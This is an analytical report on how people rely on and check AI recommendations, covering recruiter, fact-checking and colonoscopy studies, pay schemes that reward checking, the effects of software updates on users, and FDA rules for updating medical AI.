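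In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. In such a trial, researchers could introduce AI at different centres in random order and record unaided detection for a long time before and after. This would separate the effect of the AI from that of the season or a busy winter.

A loss of unaided performance could also make AI look better than it is. In randomised trials of colonoscopy, AI has raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. But if doctors in the control groups already use AI on other days, their unaided performance may have declined. Suppose it had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, as it did in Poland, and AI then raised it by 8.1 points to 30.5%. The trial would show a gain of 8.1 points, but patients would be only 2.1 points better off than before AI was introduced. Doctors in many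 trials have probably used AI too little for the full effect to appear. Still, to find out how much AI has helped its patients, a hospital should compare its results with those from before it bought the system, as well as with those from days when the system is off.

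## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI

Doctors who look less carefully when they have AI may have fallen into a habit, or they may have decided that looking carefully is no longer worth the effort. Economists usually study this decision, asking how hard people will work if they know how accurate their AI is, and whether an employer might get better results by giving them a less accurate one.

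### Forty-four job applications

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to decide which applicants for a software engineering job deserved an interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken a numeracy test in an OECD survey, so every decision had a right answer. Each recruiter worked for an hour at their usual rate, about $40 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

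Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right for about 75%, about 85% or nearly all of the applicants. The 85% AI was the best program that some 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. The near-perfect "AI" just passed on the test results. The instructions said how accurate the AI was and that the two imperfect ones had made their mistakes on close calls.

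Recruiters read four applications without AI and eight with it, learning each time whether they had decided correctly. They then read 32 more without feedback. The results below cover these 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
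| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The times and accuracies for the AI groups add Dell’Acqua's estimated effects to the average for the group without AI.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI beat the unaided group by 3.1 percentage points, and those with the 85% AI beat it by 2.1. The difference between the two AI groups is not significant (p = 0.52). Judging by that p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about four points in favour of the less accurate AI to two points in favour of the more accurate one.

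The ten-point scale gives more credit for confident right decisions and less for confident wrong ones. On this scale, recruiters with the weaker AI scored an average of 0.21 higher, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.06). One extra correct decision in 100 can raise the average score by at most 0.09, so more than half of the difference must come from how well the recruiters' confidence matched their accuracy.

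According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, yet their lead over the unaided group was 3.3 points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16. The abstract also attributes the effects to experienced recruiters. Those who described themselves as experienced gained 3.1 points from the 75% AI and 1.0 from the 85% AI, while the others gained 0.4 and 2.5. But only about 49 recruiters were in the less experienced category, or roughly a dozen per group.

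The working paper dates from 2022, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later account by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the 2022 version and calls the results "clear and striking".

### Who was asleep?

Recruiters with the better AI departed from its advice on 26% of applicants, although it was wrong on only 15%. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. This suggests that they were not blindly following its recommendations, although a summary of the experiment in Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, says they were. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI also overruled it 15% of the time, although they had been told it was right in more than 99% of cases, and almost all of those decisions were mistakes.

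The time spent on each application followed a similar pattern. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while the 75% AI made recruiters spend ten seconds longer. They did not click on significantly more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information, or puzzling over advice they did not trust. This result fits the idea that less accurate AI makes people more attentive better than the idea that more accurate AI makes them less attentive.

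The follow rates also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters erred when the AI was right and when it was wrong. With the 85% AI, recruiters must have overruled about 18 of every 85 correct recommendations and corrected about 8 of every 15 wrong ones, which gives error rates of 22% and 48%. If they kept these rates with an AI that was right only 75% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 74.4% to 71.7%. The recruiters who actually had the 75% AI scored 75.4%. The fixed-reader forecast may therefore predict a change in the wrong direction here, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

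The same calculation gives an odd result for the 75% AI. If recruiters disagreed with it on about 47 of every 100 applicants and still got 75 right, they must have corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes and overruled about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. It is hard to believe that they were right about nearly all the close calls the AI got wrong, yet wrong about almost a third of the other applicants. Perhaps the measure of following the AI was stricter than simple agreement, or the AI's accuracy on these applications was not quite 75%. This measure does not affect the accuracy results, but it does affect any conclusion about how closely recruiters followed the weaker AI.

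### A model of when to check

Dell'Acqua designed the experiment around a simple model. An applicant is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score between 0 and 1. The worker uses the score to work out how likely the applicant is to be good, then either follows the AI or checks the application personally. Checking always reveals the truth, but it takes effort, measured as a fraction C of the value of a correct decision. It is worth the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this applicant is greater than C.

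The worker makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everyone, or with a perfect AI, even though they check nobody. In between, the AI is sometimes confident enough to discourage checking but wrong. The joint accuracy of the worker and the AI therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

If half the applicants are good, the model has a neat solution. Let k be the AI's precision, so that the AI alone errs with probability 0.5^k. The joint error rate is then

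(1 / (1 + ((1 − C)/C)^(1/(k − 1))))^k

With C = 0.1, the worker checks whenever the AI is less than 90% sure. The first row of figures below uses this formula. The second changes one assumption, so that checking gives the right answer 90% of the time instead of always. (Neither calculation is in the paper.)

| Joint errors per 1,000 applicants | AI no better than guessing | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
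|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is always right | 0 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Checking is right 90% of the time | 100 | 100 | 73 | 6 |

If effort brings certainty, replacing the 75% AI with the 85% one adds six errors per 1,000, but without that assumption it prevents 27. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic model would have a J shape instead of a U, and says that the core tension would remain. It does in this example, but the dip in joint accuracy is tiny. Joint errors peak at about 105 per 1,000, when the AI is right about 68% of the time, and fall steadily as the AI improves further.

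The model also includes a theorem that people who underestimate the AI make better decisions, because distrust leads them to check more and, in the model, checking never fails. The recruiters with the near-perfect AI are a counterexample, and did 15 points worse because they distrusted it.

A more basic problem is that a worker in this model can never do worse than the AI alone, because a rational worker follows the AI unless checking would be more accurate. The recruiters with the 85% AI were ten percentage points less accurate than the AI itself, so something other than saved effort must have affected their accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak support for the model, even if the difference in its main comparison is real.

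Despite the U shape, the worker in the model is always at least as well off with a better AI, because the saved effort is worth more to the worker than the lost accuracy. Only the employer, who cares about errors and doesn't bear the effort, is worse off. The dispute over whether operators who look less often are complacent also depends on whose interests count.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) distinguishes an AI's proficiency, or how much it contributes when it works, from its reliability. In the paper's model, making an unreliable AI more proficient can reduce output, because people cut their effort by more than the AI adds. In one version of the model, there is a tipping point at which a slight improvement in reliability makes people abruptly trust the AI and change how hard they work.

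### A larger test with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the same idea on a different task. They paid 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants first saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true, adjusted so that, for example, statements given a 70% probability were true 70% of the time. Participants could search the web before deciding.

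In contrast to Dell'Acqua's result, Agarwal and colleagues found that more precise predictions led to more accurate decisions, even though people worked less when the AI was confident. People spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. If this loss of effort were severe enough, they would be right more often with vaguer predictions, such as 75% for two statements instead of 60% for one and 90% for the other, but the study found no sign of this.

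Several things could explain the difference. The recruiters' instructions gave a single accuracy figure for the AI, whereas the fact-checkers saw a separate probability for every statement and could focus on the doubtful ones. The fact-checkers also received a bonus for each correct answer and feedback throughout. The recruitment result may also be a fluke, since each group had only about 40 people.

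Fact-checkers would have done better by following the AI whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. In a follow-up experiment, they were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's predictions and 68.9% without them, while the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to overconfidence. People gave too much weight to what they had found themselves, and about the right weight to the AI's predictions. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would add 1.7 percentage points to accuracy, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. The recruiters may have been overconfident too, which would explain why they overruled the AI so often even when they knew its accuracy.

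### Paying people to check

The recruiters also had little financial reason to check the AI's answers. If the $20 bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 scored applications, each correct decision was worth about 63 cents. If careful checking caught half of the AI's mistakes, it would earn a recruiter about 5 cents per application with the 85% AI (63 cents × 0.15 × 0.5) and about 8 cents with the 75% AI.

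Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School turned this observation into a general problem in 2025, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The derivation is short. An employer pays a bonus R for each correct piece of work. The AI gets a share p of the work wrong, and a worker who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) of its mistakes. The worker's expected bonus, less the cost of effort c(e), is

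R·(1 − p + p·q(e)) − c(e)

The worker increases the effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the return to checking, which is the bonus R times the AI's error rate p times the gain in detection q′. To keep effort the same, R has to rise by the same factor that p falls, because q′ and c′ do not change. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus has to be ten times as large.

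In an invented example, checking a document takes effort that the worker values at 50 cents, and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must be at least $6.25 per correct document to make checking worthwhile. The employer then pays about $610 per 100 documents, and the worker catches eight errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum bonus rises to $62.50, and the employer pays about $6,200 per 100 documents to catch fewer than one error. In both cases, the worker values the effort of checking 100 documents at $50, and nearly all the bonus money is for documents that the AI got right.

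Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational employer might respond: limit the use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable. Suppose all the errors of the 1% AI in the example fall in a recognisable 5% of documents. The AI is then wrong on 20% of those documents, so a bonus of about $3 is enough to get people to check them, and nobody needs to check the rest.

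The paradox depends on how employers can pay people. A $62.50 fine for each error would create the same incentive as a $62.50 bonus for each correct document, and would cost the employer far less because errors are rare. The model rules out fines by assuming that pay cannot fall below zero. That is realistic for most jobs, but the threat of dismissal can work like a fine if the job is worth keeping. Radiologists do not earn a bonus for each mammogram they read correctly, but professional pride and legal liability may have the same effect on them as a fine.

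Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, asked whether a better-designed bonus could avoid the problem. They allowed pay to depend in any way on which pieces of work were correct, including through random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other workers. If pay rises by a fixed amount with each correct answer, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, as Bastani and Cachon found. Under any other scheme based on accuracy, pay for a worker who is indifferent to risk must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p).

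Yin and colleagues stress that pay still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection. But this minimum grows only logarithmically, so it doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1% and reaches three times its original level at 0.1%. The result does not guarantee that any scheme costs that little, but it allows for schemes far cheaper than a plain bonus.

### Planting mistakes

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to stop relying on the AI's natural mistakes. The employer makes the AI's output wrong on purpose in a small share ρ of tasks, called sentinels, and pays a bonus b for each one that the worker corrects. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the condition for the best effort becomes

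ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

The worker's expected bonus no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the document example, the employer could plant errors in 5% of the documents and pay $12.50 for each one the worker catches. The expected bonus is then 50 cents per document, just enough to cover the effort, whether the AI's real error rate is 10% or 0.1%. This resembles inserting artificial threat images in luggage screening, with a bonus added for catching them.

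Planting errors works only if workers can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output to imitate its usual mistakes or reusing mistakes that somebody has already corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but a very accurate AI makes few of them. Workers may also get better at catching only the kinds of error that are planted, since searchers in the luggage experiments improved only on the kinds of target that the researchers inserted.

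The model also assumes that workers never change a correct output to a wrong one, but the recruiters often did. A bonus for catching planted errors gives people a reason to change anything that looks doubtful. If the worker in the example wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good documents, that does about as much damage as an unsupervised AI with a 1% error rate. An employer would also need to plant correct outputs and deduct money for each one the worker changes.

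Making checks easier also gets people to do more of them. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The typing added work only when they disagreed with the AI. People's attitudes mattered even more, as those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

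### Mistaken beliefs about the AI

Dell'Acqua told people how accurate their AI was, but this is often impossible because nobody has measured its accuracy on their particular work. People then have to guess from experience, and they may guess badly. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge AI as they would another person, by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They may decide a chatbot can't be trusted with anything difficult after seeing it miscount the letters in a word, or trust it with easy problems that it gets wrong after seeing it solve a hard one.

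Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model what such errors do to output. A worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes some time to set up, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the result for as long as seems worthwhile. Longer reviews fix more of the AI's failures but leave time for fewer projects. With set-up time t₀, review time t and an AI that fails with probability f, the number of successful projects per hour is

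(1 − f·e^(−t)) / (t₀ + t)

The worker chooses t to maximise this, but uses a believed value of f that may be wrong. The table shows the results for a set-up time of one hour. The worker in the third column takes an AI that succeeds 15%, 30% or 50% of the time for one that succeeds 27%, 50% or 74% of the time. The worker in the last column puts the same success rates at 8%, 16% and 29%. (The paper proves the general pattern, and these figures illustrate it.)

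| AI's success rate alone | Successes per 100 hours, ability judged correctly | Ability overestimated | Ability underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 15% | 34.4 | 33.8 | 34.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

Better AI always means more successes when the worker judges the AI correctly. If the worker underestimates it, successes still rise, but more slowly, and if the worker overestimates it, they can fall. When the AI's true success rate is 30%, the overconfident worker stops reviewing and achieves less than someone working without AI. Qi and Wang show that this happens only if the overestimate is large enough. Once the AI is good enough to need no review, overestimating it does no further harm.

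This seems to contradict Dell'Acqua's model, in which better AI can do damage even if people judge it perfectly. The difference is that Dell'Acqua's worker keeps the saved effort as leisure, while Qi and Wang's worker spends it on more projects. The quality of each project can fall in both models. In the column for correct beliefs, the share of projects that succeed drops from 68% without AI to 50% with the best AI in the table, and total output rises only because the worker finishes more projects. That may suit a software company that can discard its failures, but it would not suit a screening clinic, where the number of patients is fixed and each missed cancer does harm.

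Qi and Wang also consider the employer's costs. Because the employer pays for the AI used on each project, it would like workers to attempt fewer projects and review each one longer. Workers who slightly underestimate the AI already do this, so correcting their belief could reduce profits. Charging workers for part of the AI's cost has an effect similar to underestimation, but they may stop using the AI if the charge is too high.

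### Weaker AI, different pay or no recruiter

The evidence for deliberately weakening an AI is slim. By Dell'Acqua's estimates, an employer who gave recruiters the 75% AI instead of the 85% one would gain one correct decision per 100 applications. The recruiters would spend about 19 more minutes on those applications, which would cost about $13. An employer who just followed the 85% AI would gain about ten correct decisions and need no recruiters. Planting errors also seems better than weakening the AI. Both give people more mistakes to find, but the employer knows where the planted ones are and can correct any that people miss.

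The Harvard Business School AI Institute suggests showing how confident the AI is, flagging borderline cases, or having people start work before they see a recommendation. It says that Dell'Acqua does not recommend simply switching to worse AI. There is a stronger case for an AI that is less accurate because it uses different information. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the fact-checking study, describes radiologists who counted evidence twice because they did not allow for the AI having used it too. A slightly weaker AI trained on information that the radiologists did not have could avoid this.

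Changing how people are paid makes sense where they could catch the AI's mistakes but don't try. It would help the recruiters less, because they already disagreed with the 85%-accurate AI more often than they should have. They needed a clearer idea of when their own judgement was better than the AI's, and feedback on 12 applications was evidently not enough to give them one. Correcting people's beliefs therefore has to include their beliefs about their own ability.

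Full automation gave the best results in the recruitment experiment, but the conditions were unusually favourable to it. The algorithms predicted the scores of survey participants who, unlike real applicants, had no reason to mislead them. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help applicants tailor their CVs to screening software.

An employer can also automate only the cases where the AI is confident. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked best for fact-checking. When people decided the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69%, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Showing people the AI's predictions for their share of the statements added almost nothing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly reports that splitting the cases by confidence was 90.3% accurate, better than people or AI alone. But as the human raters' unaided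 accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between rounds of the study, AI assistance stopped helping them on the cases they still handled. Assistance that included the AI's judgement and confidence made them less accurate.

The benefit of keeping people involved may shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best split between Sol and people would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made all the decisions after seeing Sol's predictions, estimated accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o. These estimates account for people putting in less effort when a prediction is confident. They also assume that people would respond to a prediction of 95% from Sol exactly as they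 did to one from GPT-4o, even after months of finding that Sol was usually right.

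## Software updates that raise accuracy and disrupt users

A newer AI model usually makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, but it may also fail on some cases that the old one got right. People who have worked with the old model may have learned which of its answers need checking. After the update, they keep checking the same kinds of answers and accept the rest, including some that are now wrong. Their decisions can then get worse even though the software is more accurate.

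Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how updates that raise accuracy can disrupt users in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know that the errors have changed, so she may make the wrong decision about some of these patients.

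### One hundred cases

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90. The new version corrects 15 of the old version's 20 errors, repeats the other 5, and makes 5 new errors on cases the old version got right. Users know which 20 cases the old version gets wrong, so they check those themselves and accept the AI's answer on the other 80.

| Per 100 cases | Old version | New version, users unaware of the change | New version, users have relearned |
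|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Cases that users check | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions if checks never fail | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Correct decisions if one check in five fails | 96 | 91 | 98 |

If checks never fail, the update lowers joint accuracy from 100% to 95%, because users don't check the five answers that have become wrong. They also waste time checking 15 answers that are now right. The update harms only people who had learned something about the old version's errors. Someone who knew nothing about them and accepted every answer would improve from 80 correct decisions to 90.

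The last row shows that users make five fewer correct decisions per 100 cases than they did before the update until they relearn where the AI fails, after which they make two more. To recover the loss, they must handle two and a half cases after relearning for every case they handled while relearning. If another update changes where the AI fails before they recover the loss, this one will have caused more wrong decisions than it prevented.

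In most of the earlier examples, the fixed-reader forecast failed because people changed their behaviour. Here users treat every case as they did before the update, but their chance of erring when the AI is wrong rises, from zero to 50% if checks never fail, because half of the AI's remaining errors are on cases they don't check. An analyst could predict this with the 2003 mammogram model by dividing the cases into those that users check and those they accept. The AI's accuracy affects the users' final accuracy only on the cases they accept, and the update made the AI less accurate on those while improving it on the cases they check.

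### Sorting boxes with Marvin

To test this on people, Bansal and colleagues hired workers on the online marketplace MTurk to play a game in which they decided whether box-like objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could become an expert at the task itself. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers saw the result each time.

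Marvin was 80% accurate at first, and a worwho accepted all its answers would earn nothing on average. But its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn. For example, it might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square. A worker who computed those objects and accepted Marvin's answers for the rest would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept its old error pattern. Another group received a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern (from all blue squares to small blue squares, for example) and so added no new errors. The third group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

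Compatible updates improved the teams' performance. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams with no update, although the update made their AI more accurate. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to users having to relearn where the AI failed.

The payoffs explain why the harm could be large. A worker who never noticed a compatible update would go on earning 3.2 cents per object. If an incompatible update put all of Marvin's errors on objects she had learned to trust, she would earn only 0.2 cents. She would do better to forget what she knew and accept everything, which would earn 1 cent. Learning the new pattern perfectly would earn 3.4 cents, barely more than before the update. (These averages follow from the game's rules and are not measured results.)

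The researchers set high penalties for wrong decisions to imitate high-stakes work, and smaller penalties would reduce the harm. The new error pattern also involved three features instead of two, and the researchers found in the full paper that patterns with more features are harder to learn. Workers with the incompatible update therefore had a harder pattern to learn than workers without an update, which may explain part of their lower scores. Workers with the compatible update also had a three-feature pattern but lost nothing if they failed to learn it.

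It is also unclear how many users know their AI's errors as well as these workers could, because real errors seldom follow a rule as simple as "blue and square". The recruiters in the hiring experiment overruled good advice so often that they can't have known clearly where their AI failed. An incompatible update would have disrupted them less, and they might have gained from the higher accuracy.

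### Measuring compatibility and training for it

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example of 100 cases, the score is 75/80, or about 94%. This sounds high, but if the two versions' errors were unrelated, the expected score would equal the new version's accuracy, which is 90%. Even if all ten of the new version's errors were new, the score would be 70/80, or 87.5%. (The workshop paper says that the score is 0 when all the errors are new. By its own formula, that happens only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right.)

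The score counts every new error, but an error does no harm if the user would have checked the case anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a "locally compatible" update, which must stay right only in cases where the old version was right and the user trusted it. This definition better reflects what affects joint performance, but to apply it, developers would have to know when each user trusts the system.

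The researchers then measured how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained models on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan, and whether a patient would die in hospital. Performance improved on all three tasks, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Its new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one got right. The new version could have been more accurate overall only if the old one was right on fewer than 62.5% of cases, so at least one of them was poor. A commercial product usually starts from far more than 200 examples, so its updates are probably more compatible than these.

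Ordinary training ignores compatibility. It adjusts the model to reduce its loss, L, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others, so a new error counts 1 + λ times as much as one the old version also made. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With λ = 4, a new error counts as much as five old ones. This roughly matches the payoffs in the game, where a new error on a trusted object costs 20 cents and correcting an old error can earn only 4.

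The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This teaches it the old version's mistakes as well, so another variant imitates the old version only where it was right.

On the three prediction tasks, developers could make an update more compatible without a significant loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably. Whether to accept that loss depends on how well users would do with each version. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could release an 87% version with no new errors instead of the 90% version. If one check in five fails, users would make 96 correct decisions per 100 cases right after the 87% update, the same as before it, and 97.4 once they had learned which answers no longer needed checking. With the 90% version, they would make 91 at first and 98 later. The 87% version would therefore avoid the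 initial drop, and in the long run users would make only 0.6 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the retraining method to individual users, to gain accuracy at the same level of compatibility. The results varied widely. In one test, where each user was defined by a family role such as "wife" or "own child", one variant improved the trade-off by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another. Personal versions would also be awkward in a hospital, where two radiologists discussing the same image might see different marks.

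### How long does the harm last?

In the game, performance fell after the update and then stabilised again. The workers had unusually good conditions for relearning, because Marvin made about 11 errors in the 75 objects after the update and a worker who accepted one immediately lost 16 cents.

A radiologist would learn much more slowly. Suppose she sees 40 cancers a year, and an update makes the AI miss 5% of them, all of a type it used to mark. She will see about two of these a year, and if she misses one herself, she may not find out until long after she has forgotten the image. She could need several years to recognise the pattern, and the manufacturer may have replaced the software by then.

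In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how reliance depends on the number and kind of errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

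The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people reacted to the number of errors, but not strongly. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had bid the expected payoff, their bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. However, they may reasonably have expected a different success rate, because this time they had to write the descriptions themselves. Their weak reaction resembles the earlier finding that people adjust to an alarm's error rates in the right direction but not far enough.

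The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that an update that moved errors from hard cases to easy ones, without changing their number, might not change people's overall willingness to use the tool. We can't tell from this result whether they would learn to check the easy cases, as they would need to. Each participant also saw only one pattern of errors, so nobody in the experiment experienced a change.

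Frequent updates might help users stay alert because they expect the software to change, even though each update makes some of their knowledge obsolete. In the engine-monitor experiment of 1993, people caught far more of the software's failures when its reliability alternated than when it stayed constant. But the participants had only four gauges to watch, so they could make up for not knowing where the next failure would occur by looking at all of them more often, which a radiologist is less able to do.

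### Changing a medical AI after it goes on sale

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the manufacturer instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

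The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. It covers AI-enabled devices in all three of the FDA's main routes to market. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

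The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), does not specify whether an update needs tests with human users. Its questions for manufacturers include whether testing on a database is sufficient or whether "the user need[s] to interact with the device to evaluate the performance". The answer depends on the device and on the test methods the FDA accepts when it authorises the plan.

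The FDA's hypothetical examples mostly describe tests of the software alone. In one, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor to raise fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. In another, retraining makes software more sensitive to misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Both updates follow their authorised plans and need no new application. Neither example mentions measuring how nurses or radiologists respond to the new version. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer must also check the updated recommendations against patients' outcomes.

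The monitor example is fairly reassuring, since the alarm studies suggest that people respond better to alarms when fewer are false. The feeding-tube example is less reassuring, because the software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue and greater sensitivity may bring more false warnings. The guidance does include a question for manufacturers about how they will prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity.

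### Threshold or algorithm?

The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection aids for radiology is more specific about tests with readers. A manufacturer may not need a new reader study if it tests the old and new versions on the same images and finds one of the following:

- The new version is more sensitive, and its false-mark rate is stable or better.
- It makes fewer false marks, and its sensitivity is stable or better.
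- Its curve of sensitivity against false marks per case, drawn for all possible thresholds, is better.

The new version's true and false marks must also be "reasonably consistent" with the old version's in location and extent.

A better algorithm can meet these conditions with standalone tests alone, but a change of threshold normally cannot, because it only moves the device to another point on the same curve. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but adds false marks, and raising it does the reverse. A substantial change of threshold therefore does not qualify for this exemption, though a very small one might if the measure that got worse still counted as stable. The FDA accepts that standalone tests may be enough in other situations and invites manufacturers to ask.

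This distinction fits the evidence on thresholds, because readers notice changes in false marks and may respond in either direction. But the exemption for better algorithms still relies on a forecast that assumes readers' behavior won't change.

The rule about consistent marks reduces the risk. The FDA says that two devices with similar error rates may mark different structures, which could make a meaningful difference in the clinic. It suggests reporting how many of the true marks the two versions share, a measure close to Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score. It also asks for the overlap between false marks, which their score leaves out. For example, a reader who has learned to dismiss the old version's marks on harmless calcium deposits would have to learn to dismiss a different kind of false mark if the new version marked folds of tissue instead.

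The guidance does not specify how much overlap is enough. Suppose the versions in the example of 100 cases are detection aids, and the cases are cancers. The old aid marks 80 of the cancers, and the new one marks 90, including 75 of those 80. If the new aid makes no more false marks than the old one, it meets the first condition, and a manufacturer could argue that keeping 94% of the old true marks is reasonably consistent.

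The effect on patients depends on what readers have learned. Suppose they miss 20% of marked cancers and 40% of unmarked cancers of a type they know the old aid overlooks. With the old aid, they miss 16 of the 80 marked cancers and 8 of the 20 unmarked ones, or 24 in all. With the new one, they miss 18 of the 90 marked cancers and 2 of the 5 that both versions overlook. If they also miss 4 of the 5 cancers that only the old aid marked, the total is again 24, so the update doesn't reduce the number of missed cancers. This result is still milder than in the example where users accepted answers without looking, because these readers examine every image.

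### Telling users and watching the results

Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should tell users about updates and any differences in performance. The labelling should state that the device has a change control plan and that updates may alter how it performs. The guidance also includes questions about whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether the manufacturer can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

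The doctor who trusted her AI on elderly patients needed to know which kinds of patient the new version had started to get wrong, which overall sensitivity and specificity would not have shown her. Manufacturers could often learn this from tests they already have to run, because the FDA asks them to compare each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. The second comparison is more useful here because users have learned the errors of the version being replaced.

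The FDA guidance also covers software that retrains itself automatically, so some updates may have no clear starting date. It includes devices that adapt to each hospital, which means a radiologist who works at two hospitals might use two versions of the same product with different weaknesses. The FDA recommends that plans set limits on automatic changes and describe what would justify a local change.

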